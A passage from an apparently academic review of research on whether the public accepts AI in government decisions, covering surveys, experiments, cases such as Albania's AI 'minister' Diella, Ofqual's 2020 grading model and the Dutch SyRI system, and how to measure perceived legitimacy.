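*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) offers policymakers five principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, an office should remain able to work without the model. It should treat the model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources, and name a person who answers for each decision. It should also look for groups that the model under-represents,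 and disclose more about its use of AI when the AI contributes to the substance of a policy than when it only tidies the wording.

These principles suit officials who have to defend what they sign. Checking sources would catch the invented article numbers in the Romanian statements. But if the competence trap is real, people skip that check when a text looks professional, and Fourie and colleagues give no evidence on how to prevent this.

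Luo and colleagues set stricter conditions for simulations of whole populations. They say policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings, or simulate people without their participation. Policymakers should also record who made each important choice, have someone independent validate the results, and let affected people contest them. Ordinary accuracy tests can't validate simulations of policies that no government has adopted. The researchers also worry that an imperfect result, once on the official record, becomes the baseline for later decisions.

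The stadium simulation would not meet some of these conditions, even though the officials trusted it. The people who wanted to use it also judged whether it was realistic, and there is no sign that students, relatives or disabled visitors helped to design it. A wheelchair user would probably have asked about ramps before the researchers built the second version. Inviting a few of the people whose escape routes were under discussion would have taken little effort, though full participation may seem excessive for a graduation ceremony.

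The two proposals differ mainly in who they rely on to find mistakes. Suppose the housing office used a simulation to test a new points scheme. Under the CRAFT principles, officials would ask what the model might have missed about pensioners and look for better sources. Luo and colleagues would also have pensioners help choose the scenarios and let them challenge the results before the council voted.

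## Surveys of what the public would accept

A poll is the cheapest way for a city council to find out whether residents would accept its housing AI. Pollsters can question thousands of people from across a country, whereas the researchers who worked with officials questioned a few dozen. But polls usually ask about "AI" in general, without describing a particular system or any reasons it might give.

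### Helping politicians and replacing them

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports on an online survey conducted in November 2024, with complete answers from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated how far they would support or oppose several political uses of AI. One was AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and another was "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". A companion study, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), covers two more uses from the same survey, "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

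| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament (MPs) | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Only one of these eight averages is above the middle of the scale. In the UK, nearly four in five people gave the lowest answer for AI or robots making decisions. Almost half did so for AI that helps MPs, even though they were told the decisions would be better.

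Pickering and colleagues describe people in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine administration, which seems generous for a British average of 2.72, below the midpoint of 3. But the midpoint is hard to interpret because the question covered both support and opposition, while the scale ran from no support to complete support. Some people may have chosen 3 to express moderate support and others to stay neutral, so the ranking of the four uses is more reliable than their distances from the midpoint.

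A housing AI is hard to place in this ranking because its work seems to include both simple tasks, such as adding up an applicant's points, and complex ones, such as judging whether her overcrowding is "serious". The questions contained no examples, so respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as complex.

Support was higher in Japan for all four uses. Pickering and colleagues link this to a long-standing Japanese optimism about robots and automation. However, in a 2025 comparison of more than 30 countries included in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement with statements about AI, including statements about trust and excitement. A simpler explanation is that Japanese respondents chose middle answers more often. On all seven of the survey's attitude questions, which covered trust, politics, risk and feelings about AI,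 Japanese answers were less spread out than British ones. People who avoid the ends of a scale will appear more favourable to any proposal that most others firmly reject.

### The poll with a majority for algorithms in parliament

One widely quoted poll seems to contradict these results. In 2021, IE University in Spain published a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries. It found that 51% of Europeans favoured "reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm", in the words of a summary republished by The Living Library.

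Other accounts word the survey question differently. NBC Washington describes an AI "that would have access to their data", and Lago (2021), in *Is it too soon to automate policy?*, quotes the phrase "artificial intelligence algorithm". The headline of IE University's press release turned this into a wish to "replace national MPs with robots". These can't all be the wording respondents read, and the headline omits that only some MPs would be replaced.

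In all of the fuller wordings, the question combined two proposals, reducing the number of politicians and giving their seats to an algorithm. Someone who wanted fewer politicians and didn't much care what happened to the empty seats could say yes without wanting an algorithm to govern. A person could also consistently support giving an algorithm a few dozen seats, where the remaining human politicians could outvote it, but oppose AI "taking decisions for politicians", which would leave them nothing to vote on.

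The majority is also very narrow. With roughly 2,000 European respondents, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be below half. Support varied widely between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of people in the UK were against the idea, along with 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. Both surveys therefore found that most people in Britain were opposed. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against. With about 250 people per country, each national figure could be off by about six points.

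Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) quotes Oscar Jonsson, an academic director at IE University, who attributed this support to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". But Pickering and colleagues did not find that the people who trusted their government least were the keenest to let AI decide, as would be expected if distrust were the main reason. In the UK, trust in government had no significant relationship with support for AI taking politicians' decisions, and in Japan people who trusted the government more were slightly keener.

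This doesn't rule out distrust as an explanation of the 51%, because Pickering and colleagues didn't offer anyone the option of simply having fewer politicians. A pollster could test this by asking half the sample only about cutting seats. If 45% supported the cut alone and 51% supported giving those seats to an algorithm, most of the apparent enthusiasm for AI would be a wish for a smaller parliament.

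### Who is more favourable

People who trusted government more also tended to be more supportive of AI in administration. For routine tasks in the UK, the most trusting people scored about 0.8 points higher on the five-point scale than the least trusting, after Pickering and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, politics and other traits. When they also adjusted for attitudes to AI, the gap fell to about 0.4 points.

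Confidence with the technology mattered more in Japan than in the UK. People in Japan who fully agreed that they knew how AI could help them scored about 0.6 points higher on routine tasks, and 0.9 points higher on complex ones, than those who fully disagreed. In the UK, the gaps were 0.3 and 0.4 points. The largest British gap, 2.1 points on routine tasks, was between people who fully agreed and those who fully disagreed that AI has many beneficial applications. But thinking that AI is beneficial and supporting its use are almost the same opinion, so the first does little to explain the second.

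Men and younger people were generally more favourable. British graduates were more favourable than others to AI that helps MPs, but less favourable to AI that decides for MPs. Graduates may have judged the two roles separately, while some other respondents may have mainly expressed a general view of AI.

Political ideology has no consistent effect across countries. In the UK, people on the right were more supportive of both parliamentary uses. In Japan, Pickering and colleagues say that the left was more supportive, but their figures show no significant difference. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) found the opposite of the British pattern among 703 Jewish Israelis. On a six-point scale, support for using AI in government decisions averaged 3.14 among people in the centre and on the left and 2.85 among people on the right.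 The difference is small, and both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5.

The Israeli survey took place in April 2023, during mass protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. People in the centre and on the left rated their warmth towards the government at an average of 12 out of 100, while people on the right averaged 49. Among the centre and left, those who felt less able to influence politics were slightly more supportive of AI.

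In both Israel and the UK, the side more favourable to AI was out of power; in Britain, a Labour government had taken office four months before the survey. People may like the idea of AI in government more when they dislike the humans it would advise or replace. That would also fit the American experiment in which AI did relatively well in policing. But two countries are too few to establish this explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that Britons who trusted the government were more open to AI in administration.

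### Reading a results table with an opinion about AI

A city might expect sceptical residents to come round once it publishes good results. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether people read such results correctly. *Motivated reasoning* is interpreting evidence in a way that protects what one already believes. In their first experiment, 1,692 Germans saw figures on how satisfied applicants for parking permits had been. One version looked like this:

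| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 |

The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI had a higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so the clerks had the higher rate. The rest saw the same figures labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", and their attitudes to AI made no difference to whether they got the answer right.

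When the labels mentioned AI, people's attitudes had a large effect on their answers. Those whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw the neutral labels, while those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. AI enthusiasts were biased as well as sceptics, and tended to overlook cases where the clerks had done better.

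A second experiment, with 2,464 people, produced a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome results led people to wrong conclusions, but welcome results didn't make them more accurate. Opinions about whether the state should regulate AI more strictly had a much less consistent effect than general feelings about AI.

Participants may have been guessing rather than defending their beliefs. Only 52% of answers about parking permits were correct, barely better than chance, so many participants probably couldn't work out the rates and may have guessed that the side they expected to win had won. If so, a city could reduce the problem by printing the rates, "83%" and "78%", though Hemesath and Tepe didn't test this. Either way, a poll taken after the city publishes an audit would partly measure what residents thought of AI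 before they read the audit.

### Getting a job from an algorithm

In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers tested whether people change their minds about AI decisions once an AI has made one about them. The participants were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers first asked them whether they supported using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and approving visas. Most were opposed, especially for decisions that punish people.

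Three days later, the workers learned whether they had got a task that paid $3 or one that paid $1. The researchers chose at random which task each worker got and whether to tell them that an algorithm or a named member of staff had made the decision. Several days after the task, what looked like a different employer asked the workers about public decisions again, and 1,502 answered.

Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to the workers' views on AI in public policy, whether it had given them the good job or the bad one. But workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it, which shows they had noticed the algorithm. Some complained that an algorithm couldn't know how well they would perform, but workers with a human boss made much the same complaint about her.

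What the workers read changed their views. Each worker rated the tone of eight expert comments on one topic: the benefits of AI, its risks, or fashion. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read about the benefits were 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about the risks were 8 points less likely. Support for using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. Workers who were sceptical at the start became more favourable after reading about the benefits, so they weren't just accepting what they already believed.

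This seems to conflict with the German results, but the two studies measured different things. The Germans had to work out an answer from a confusing table, while the Americans read arguments in plain sentences and chose the most persuasive. People may be bad at reading unwelcome statistics and still be open to an unwelcome argument. This suggests that a housing office's residents might respond better to a clear account of how the AI helps than to a table of results, but also that an office with a poor system could win support with well-chosen comments.

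The finding about experience applies more narrowly. The workers lost at most $2, and the algorithm belonged to a private employer. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which had come out a few months earlier. A family that loses a flat because of a government AI might well generalise from the experience.

### Polls from autumn 2026

O'Sullivan (2026), in *Using it, not trusting it*, reports a survey by Futurescot, a technology news outlet, of 130 public-sector staff in Scotland. Their workplaces used AI tools every day, but their trust in AI averaged 4.5 out of 10. A city therefore can't assume that people trust an AI system because they use it heavily. The survey was small and covered employees rather than the general public.

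*Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Partnership for Public Service poll in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, down from 33%. If trust in government affects support for AI in the United States as it seems to in Britain and Japan, this decline would make Americans less likely to support introducing it. But a difference in support between people who trust government and people who don't, measured at one time, doesn't prove that support falls whenever trust does.

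On 5 October, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how far they would trust a federal AI chatbot with their questions about public services. The question is more specific than most, but it concerns information, and people might happily let a chatbot tell them an office's opening hours without letting it decide their claim.

The government had launched a chatbot on America.gov six days before YouGov's poll. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election and then stopped answering certain political questions. Someone who told YouGov that they wouldn't trust such a chatbot could have been thinking of AI's mistakes, the administration, or this news story.

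In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* that the public want to know more about how governments use AI. This gives a housing office a reason to explain its decisions, but people who ask for an explanation may still reject the one they get.

### An AI that respondents have to imagine

Before introducing an AI system, a council can use a poll about unspecified AI to learn how wary residents are, which tasks worry them most, and which groups will be hardest to persuade. If nearly four in five Britons reject AI or robots making decisions for politicians in the strongest terms available, a government that tries it can expect strong opposition.

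But such a poll can't show whether people would accept particular reasons, because it doesn't contain any. Suppose two residents are asked whether they would accept AI in housing decisions. One says yes because she imagines a calculator that adds up points, while the other says no because she imagines a chatbot that judges her character. If both read a letter refusing an applicant who had 62 points and needed 65, they might agree that the decision was fair. In the German experiment by Henning and Langenbach, people's ratings of automated letters depended heavily on the reasons in them. A general question about automated decisions would have produced one figure for all of those letters.

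Asking about legitimacy directly doesn't solve this. Gur and colleagues found that people who expected AI decisions to be fair, equal and safe were more supportive of using them, on both the left and the right. They acknowledge that they didn't specify what the AI would do or find out what each side meant by fairness. One person may think a process is fair if it treats everyone alike, while another may think it's fair only if she can give her view.

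A favourable survey answer is also not consent in Beetham's sense. Voters know that their votes will have consequences, but the Europeans who told IE University that they would give seats to an algorithm had no reason to think that this would happen as a result.

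## What happened when governments put AI in decision-making roles

When a government uses AI to make decisions, people who dislike the idea can protest, sue or appeal, and their placards and legal claims show what they object to. In a survey, they can do little more than choose the lowest rating.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella ("sun" in Albanian) started as a chatbot on the government's e-Albania website in January 2025. As Nicole Anliker reported for the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, it answered questions and guided people through online services. A few months later it gained a speaking avatar, a woman in traditional northern Albanian dress. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft.

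On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, says Diella was to assess every bid for a public contract independently and objectively. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that it would take all decisions on tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free". At the time, Albania ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index, and the mayor of the capital was in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts.

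Rama's argument has some appeal, since a program can't take a bribe. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people rated AI inspectors above human ones for a similar reason. But a program can still favour a bidder if a corrupt official chooses the criteria or enters the data. Assessing bids also takes judgement, for example about whether a builder who bids low can finish the road.

The following week, Rama gave part of his speaking time in parliament to the avatar. Its script included a complaint about critics who had called it unconstitutional and the line "this has hurt me", according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Opposition members banged their fists on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The newspaper Tirana Times wrote that many Albanians found the symbolism troubling because the proposed cure for corruption was both virtual and foreign, though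 this is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement of public opinion.

### What Diella actually decided

None of these accounts names a tender that Diella decided. Eleven months after the announcement, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described Diella's work on tenders as something Rama expected "eventually", and noted that the government had yet to explain fully how it would oversee them. In an undated statement, published as the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj set only a target of having AI in public procurement by the autumn of the following year.

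By contrast, according to Koha's retelling of a New York Times report, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations thought the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This claim is hard to reconcile with the government's own timetable, and we can learn little from it without a tender to examine.

Albanians have reacted only to Diella's title and the promise of what it would do. No losing bidder has received a written explanation from Diella to accept or reject, so the case can't show what people think of its reasoning. It does show that a government can provoke a dispute over an AI's right to make decisions before the AI has made any.

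### The investigation of the agency that built it

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors acted against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI. Its director and deputy director were put under house arrest (Tirana Times, *Case Involving Critical State Infrastructure Adds to Albania’s Growing High Level Corruption*, 2025). Prosecutors suspected officials of fixing 12 tenders (Albanian Daily News, *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*). Many of the contracts were for maintaining government servers.

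The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project published more of the allegations in August 2026. According to IntelliNews's summary, prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some paid in cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors had charged the two officials and two technology company owners but had not yet indicted them. Later that month, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

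Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. A reader could easily miss this because the headline of Pérez (2026), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, describes the minister created to fight corruption as having ended up entangled in a tender plot.

Still, the case gives Albanians a reason to distrust the authorities behind the software, however well it works. If the allegations are true, the people in charge of a system meant to prevent corruption were selling contracts themselves. An outside audit of Diella's code, criteria and records would resolve part of that doubt.

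Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Even an AI that scored every bid perfectly would not have protected him, and a right of appeal doesn't help people who can't use it safely.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. Those clauses made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The members argued that the president had set up a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution or the law, and had bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister.

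On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. It found that the request did not fit any of three kinds of case it has the power to hear, according to its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026).

| What the court can review | Why it declined |
|---|---|
| Whether general rules comply with the constitution | The clauses affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule |
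| Disputes between branches of government over their powers | The 39 members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one |
| Whether a constitutional office-holder is eligible and properly appointed | Diella is not an office-holder, whatever the decrees call it |

These grounds are procedural. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) correctly reports that the decrees stay in force, but the court did not hold that an AI may decide tenders or that the decrees were sound.

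The court's remarks on public power were closer to what the opposition wanted. The court concluded from the rule of law that using AI cannot change who exercises public powers under the constitution or who answers for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace such powers.

The third ground is a reason for not hearing the case, but it is also a finding about what Diella is. The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court called the virtual minister a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on choosing ministers don't apply to it. It also lacks what makes a ministry a legal body, such as staff, property and responsibility for its acts. The court treated it as an instrument for processing procurement data.

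The members of parliament therefore lost partly because the court found that no machine legally held a minister's powers, as they had claimed. The ruling favored Rama, but this finding is at odds with his promise that the AI would take all the decisions. If the court's remarks hold, a human official must remain legally answerable for every contract, and a losing bidder would have someone to take to court. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the clauses down as unconstitutional.

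Officials who rely on an AI tool every day still need rules for using it, even if a court rules that the tool creates no new powers. Before the ruling, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), a human rights committee and a policy centre in Albania, had complained that the government introduced Diella without a clear legal basis. The country's guidance on AI was not binding and did not require oversight or an assessment of the effects on human rights.

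### Swedish jobseekers and an opaque assessment

Since 2020, Sweden's Public Employment Service has used a statistical tool to help decide which jobseekers get support from private contractors who match people with jobs. A neural network assesses how much help each person needs and can classify someone as too far from the job market for this support.

*Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) found a wide gap between the agency's ambitions for trustworthy AI and its practice. The network was opaque, managers lacked the technical knowledge to understand it fully, and pressure to be efficient often took priority over ethical concerns and involving the people affected.

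The opacity causes a different problem for each side of the desk. A caseworker can read out the result, but she can't trace how the network reached it, so she has little basis for judging whether this jobseeker is an exception. The jobseeker needs to know which facts mattered. Suppose she learns that the system considered her age, her education and her time out of work. If a missing diploma made the difference, she could send it in. If it was her age, she could do nothing about it, but she might have grounds for a complaint about discrimination. A list of inputs doesn't let her tell these situations apart. Berman gave another paper on these decisions a title that such a jobseeker might have chosen, *Too Far Away from the Job Market – Says Who?*

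Unlike Revenue NSW, which used decision trees, the Swedish agency accepted a model whose results staff couldn't trace, for decisions where the people affected have more reason to ask for an explanation.

### Exam grades in England, 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used a statistical model to calculate grades instead. The model used no machine learning, but people made most of the same objections to it that they now make to AI.

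For each subject, teachers gave every student a predicted grade and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. In larger classes, the model used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It took the school's results from previous years, adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Suppose 20 students took history at a school where one in 20 had usually failed. If their earlier exam results were similar to those of previous years' students, the model would fail the lowest-ranked student, even if every student had done passing work.

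When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. Students marched on the Department for Education and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. Four days later, the government gave in and let students have the predicted grade wherever it was higher.

Some students complained of errors because they were sure they would have done better in the exam. In many cases nobody could check, since the exam never took place. Students in very small classes kept the grades their teachers gave them, which helped private schools because they have more classes of that size.

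Even perfect accuracy would not have resolved other complaints. A bright student at a school with poor past results faced a lower limit on her grade because of students who had left before she arrived. Like the housing applicant judged by past tenants, she was given a reason based on other people's records. Appeals were also restricted. A student couldn't appeal on her own behalf, and her school could appeal only on narrow grounds, which did not include the teachers' ranking. Two days after the results, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours.

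Lack of consultation is harder to blame, because Ofqual had asked the public about its plans in April and received more than 12,000 responses. But people commented on principles, such as keeping grades in line with earlier years, and couldn't see whose grades those principles would lower. Schuster and Kilov's objection to public input into AI training applies here too, even though Ofqual's model was simple enough to describe in a paragraph.

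The model did limit grade inflation. Teachers' predictions were generous, and after the reversal the share of top grades rose to about 38%, from 25% the year before. The public preferred the more inflated results, but the reversal also raised many students' grades and lowered no one's, so this preference doesn't by itself show that people cared more about fair reasons than about accuracy. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although ministers had asked Ofqual to prevent grade inflation.

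### A Dutch fraud system that nobody could inspect

The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined personal data from many public bodies, including records of work, taxes, benefits and housing, to flag people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A flag did not itself stop anyone's benefits, so SyRI's role was formally advisory.

Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled for them on 5 February 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to verify how it worked. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection.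 It also had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had flagged them.

The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had falsely accused anyone. A low error rate would not have been enough to save the law, because neither the court nor the people in the database could have checked it. People also can't contest a flag they don't know about. Lazar suggests letting elected representatives examine secrets of this kind in confidence. That might have met part of the objection, but the residents whose files the system searched would still have learned nothing.

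Consent was more mixed than in Albania because the Dutch parliament had passed a law authorising SyRI. That law gave the system the statutory basis that critics said Diella lacked. By Beetham's account, this would satisfy only the first level of legitimacy. The court's ruling, which the government did not appeal, shows that a lawfully enacted rule can still fail a higher legal standard.

### A law written by ChatGPT

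In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. After it took effect, councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The Associated Press reported the story that November in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT*.

Rosário had given the chatbot a 49-word prompt and submitted the draft without telling the other 35 councillors where it came from. He said it would have been unfair to residents if the proposal had failed only because an AI wrote it. The chatbot had also contributed some of the policy, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter.

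The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called this a dangerous precedent. He later softened and said that drafting with AI would become a trend, fortunately or unfortunately. The complaint was more about secrecy than about the text, which every councillor had approved and had been able to read. Elected people made the decision, so the AI's right to decide was never really in question. But a councillor who knew that an AI wrote the text might have asked where the deadline came from and whether the city could afford it.

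The recorded reactions came mostly from politicians and commentators. Nobody seems to have asked residents what they thought. The ordinance saved them money, so they had little reason to complain.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Role of the AI or model | Reasons given | Route of appeal | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | Announced as the decider of tenders, documented as a website assistant | None for any tender | Not yet set out in detail | Uproar in parliament, a failed court challenge |
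| Swedish employment service | Advises on who gets support | Result of an opaque network | Through the agency, with little to argue from | Criticism from researchers |
| Exam grades | Calculated the grades | Public method based partly on the school's past results | Schools only, on narrow grounds | Street protests, reversal in four days |
| SyRI | Flagged people for investigation | Secret model | Hard to use without notice of a flag | Lawsuit, law found in breach of human rights |
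| Porto Alegre | Drafted an ordinance | AI's part kept secret until after the vote | The council could amend or repeal it | Criticism of the secrecy, later softened |

How quickly people object seems to depend more on how visible the system's decisions are than on how much harm they do. Exam students in England all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. People whom SyRI flagged often did not know it, and organisations with lawyers had to object for them. Swedish jobseekers encounter the system individually, in appointments, and may assume that the caseworker made the decision. An office could therefore think people accept a system when they have not noticed it.

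### Learning from scandals

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong or sounded outlandish. They prove that certain objections exist and can get a system shut down even when nobody has shown that it makes many mistakes. They also help explain how failures happened, because lawsuits and inquiries force governments to release documents they would otherwise withhold.

Scandals alone can't show which features of government algorithms cause public rejection, because those features may be just as common in systems that never became scandals. For example, a country might have 200 government algorithms, ten of which became scandals. If eight of those ten had no usable appeal, a journalist who looked only at the ten might conclude that missing appeals cause scandals. But if 152 of the other 190 had no usable appeal either, the rate would be 80% in both groups, and a missing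 appeal would have made no difference to the chance of a scandal.

Choosing successes, such as Revenue NSW, is just as misleading as choosing failures, because failed projects might have used the same practices. The Swedish system is a useful case partly because researchers didn't wait for a public outcry before examining it.

These cases are also a poor match for current technology. The exam model and SyRI produced only scores or flags, with no written explanation. The two cases with a language model didn't involve a person reading an AI's reasons for turning her down. To study that situation, a researcher could pick systems at random from a public list, such as the Dutch government's algorithm register, and contact people whose applications the systems had helped to refuse, including the many who never complained.

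## How to measure acceptance separately from accuracy

A researcher who contacts people whom a government system has refused still has to decide what to ask them and which of their actions to observe. The system's test scores don't measure whether these people accept its decisions, and neither do even detailed benchmarks for policy prediction.

### What PolicyCast scores

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a language model can use material from before a decision to predict whether an AI policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will benefit or harm them. The tests use PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies, such as bills and national strategies, and 711 published expert analyses.

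The best model scored 0.62 at identifying affected groups, where 1 is perfect and the score falls for missed groups and wrongly named ones. It scored 0.85 at telling benefit from harm. A model that read only the text of 99 bills scored 0.80 at predicting whether they would pass. A rule that checked only whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, because Congress enacts so few bills on AI. A forecaster can therefore predict passage well without considering any argument for or against a bill.

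Suppose a model correctly predicts that a city council will pass a points scheme favouring families over pensioners, and that pensioners will be worse off.

| Correct prediction | Where PolicyCast gets such answers | What the score doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme passes | Official records | Whether opponents think the council passed it properly |
| It affects pensioners | Annotators or AI models, working from documents | Whether pensioners think they had a say |
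| It harms them | Annotators or AI models, working from documents | Whether they accept the harm and the reasons for it |

Two annotators who labelled the same 90 cases agreed on 72%, and on 95% of the cases where both chose either benefit or harm. The labels seem reasonable for forecasting, but Le and colleagues acknowledge that the expert assessments record judgements, not measured welfare. Nobody asked the stakeholders for their own views. A pensioner harmed by a scheme might accept it because the council debated it openly, and a mother who benefits might think it unfair.

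### Turning beliefs into questionnaire items

Researchers usually measure such beliefs by asking people how much they agree with several statements, called *items*, and combining the answers into a *scale*. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) measured procedural justice in hiring and bail with items stating, for example, that decisions "are free of bias" and "are based on accurate information". Separate items covered respect and dignity.

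*From tools to thieves* (2025) measured trust with one item for each of the three grounds that Mayer and colleagues named. People rated whether AI would produce accurate output (ability), have a positive effect on most people (benevolence), and be "safe and secure to use" (integrity). The last item is a poor measure of integrity, since an applicant can believe that the housing AI is secure but ignores the council's rules.

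It also matters whether survey items are about the government or the software it uses. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* lists earlier items on whether a municipality "is capable" and "is effective". An applicant might agree with both and still distrust the software the municipality bought.

Perceived legitimacy is harder to measure, because the items have to be about the right to decide. One approach, according to *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors*, is to ask whether people feel a duty to obey even when they disagree. Researchers studying the US Supreme Court long relied on a question about confidence in its leaders. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003) found in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* that the answers mixed short-term and long-term judgements of the Court. They designed other items, which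 Armaly lists in *Influence of Politicians on Public Support for the Judiciary*. One is the statement that it might be better to abolish the Court if it started making decisions that most people disagree with. People who reject this statement support the Court even when they dislike its rulings.

A city couldn't just replace "Supreme Court" with "housing AI" in that item. An applicant might sensibly want to scrap software that makes unpopular decisions and still think that the housing office is entitled to decide her case. A better item would be "The office had the right to decide my application in this way, even if I dislike the result."

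### What reliability can show

If several items measure the same belief, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this internal reliability. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, where *k* is the number of items:

α = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

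When answers to the items rise and fall together, the total score varies much more than the separate items would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers often look for at least 0.7. If the items all vary by about the same amount and their average correlation is *r*, the formula becomes:

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Palace, Madan and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,262 Americans about the politician or level of government they held most responsible for handling the pandemic. The 16 items covered lawfulness, fair procedure, fair distribution and effectiveness. Their average correlation was 0.836, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.988.

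Ratings of fair procedure and fair distribution had a correlation of 0.95, so respondents barely distinguished between them. Palace and colleagues think people were mostly expressing general approval or disapproval of a politician. The scale was consistent, but it may have measured something closer to liking than to legitimacy.

Alpha also rises when researchers add items. Wuttke and colleagues measured loss of control with two items, including the statement that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". Alpha was about 0.75, which implies a correlation of 0.6 between the items. Sixteen items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would have a higher alpha, 0.87.

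### Measuring liking by mistake

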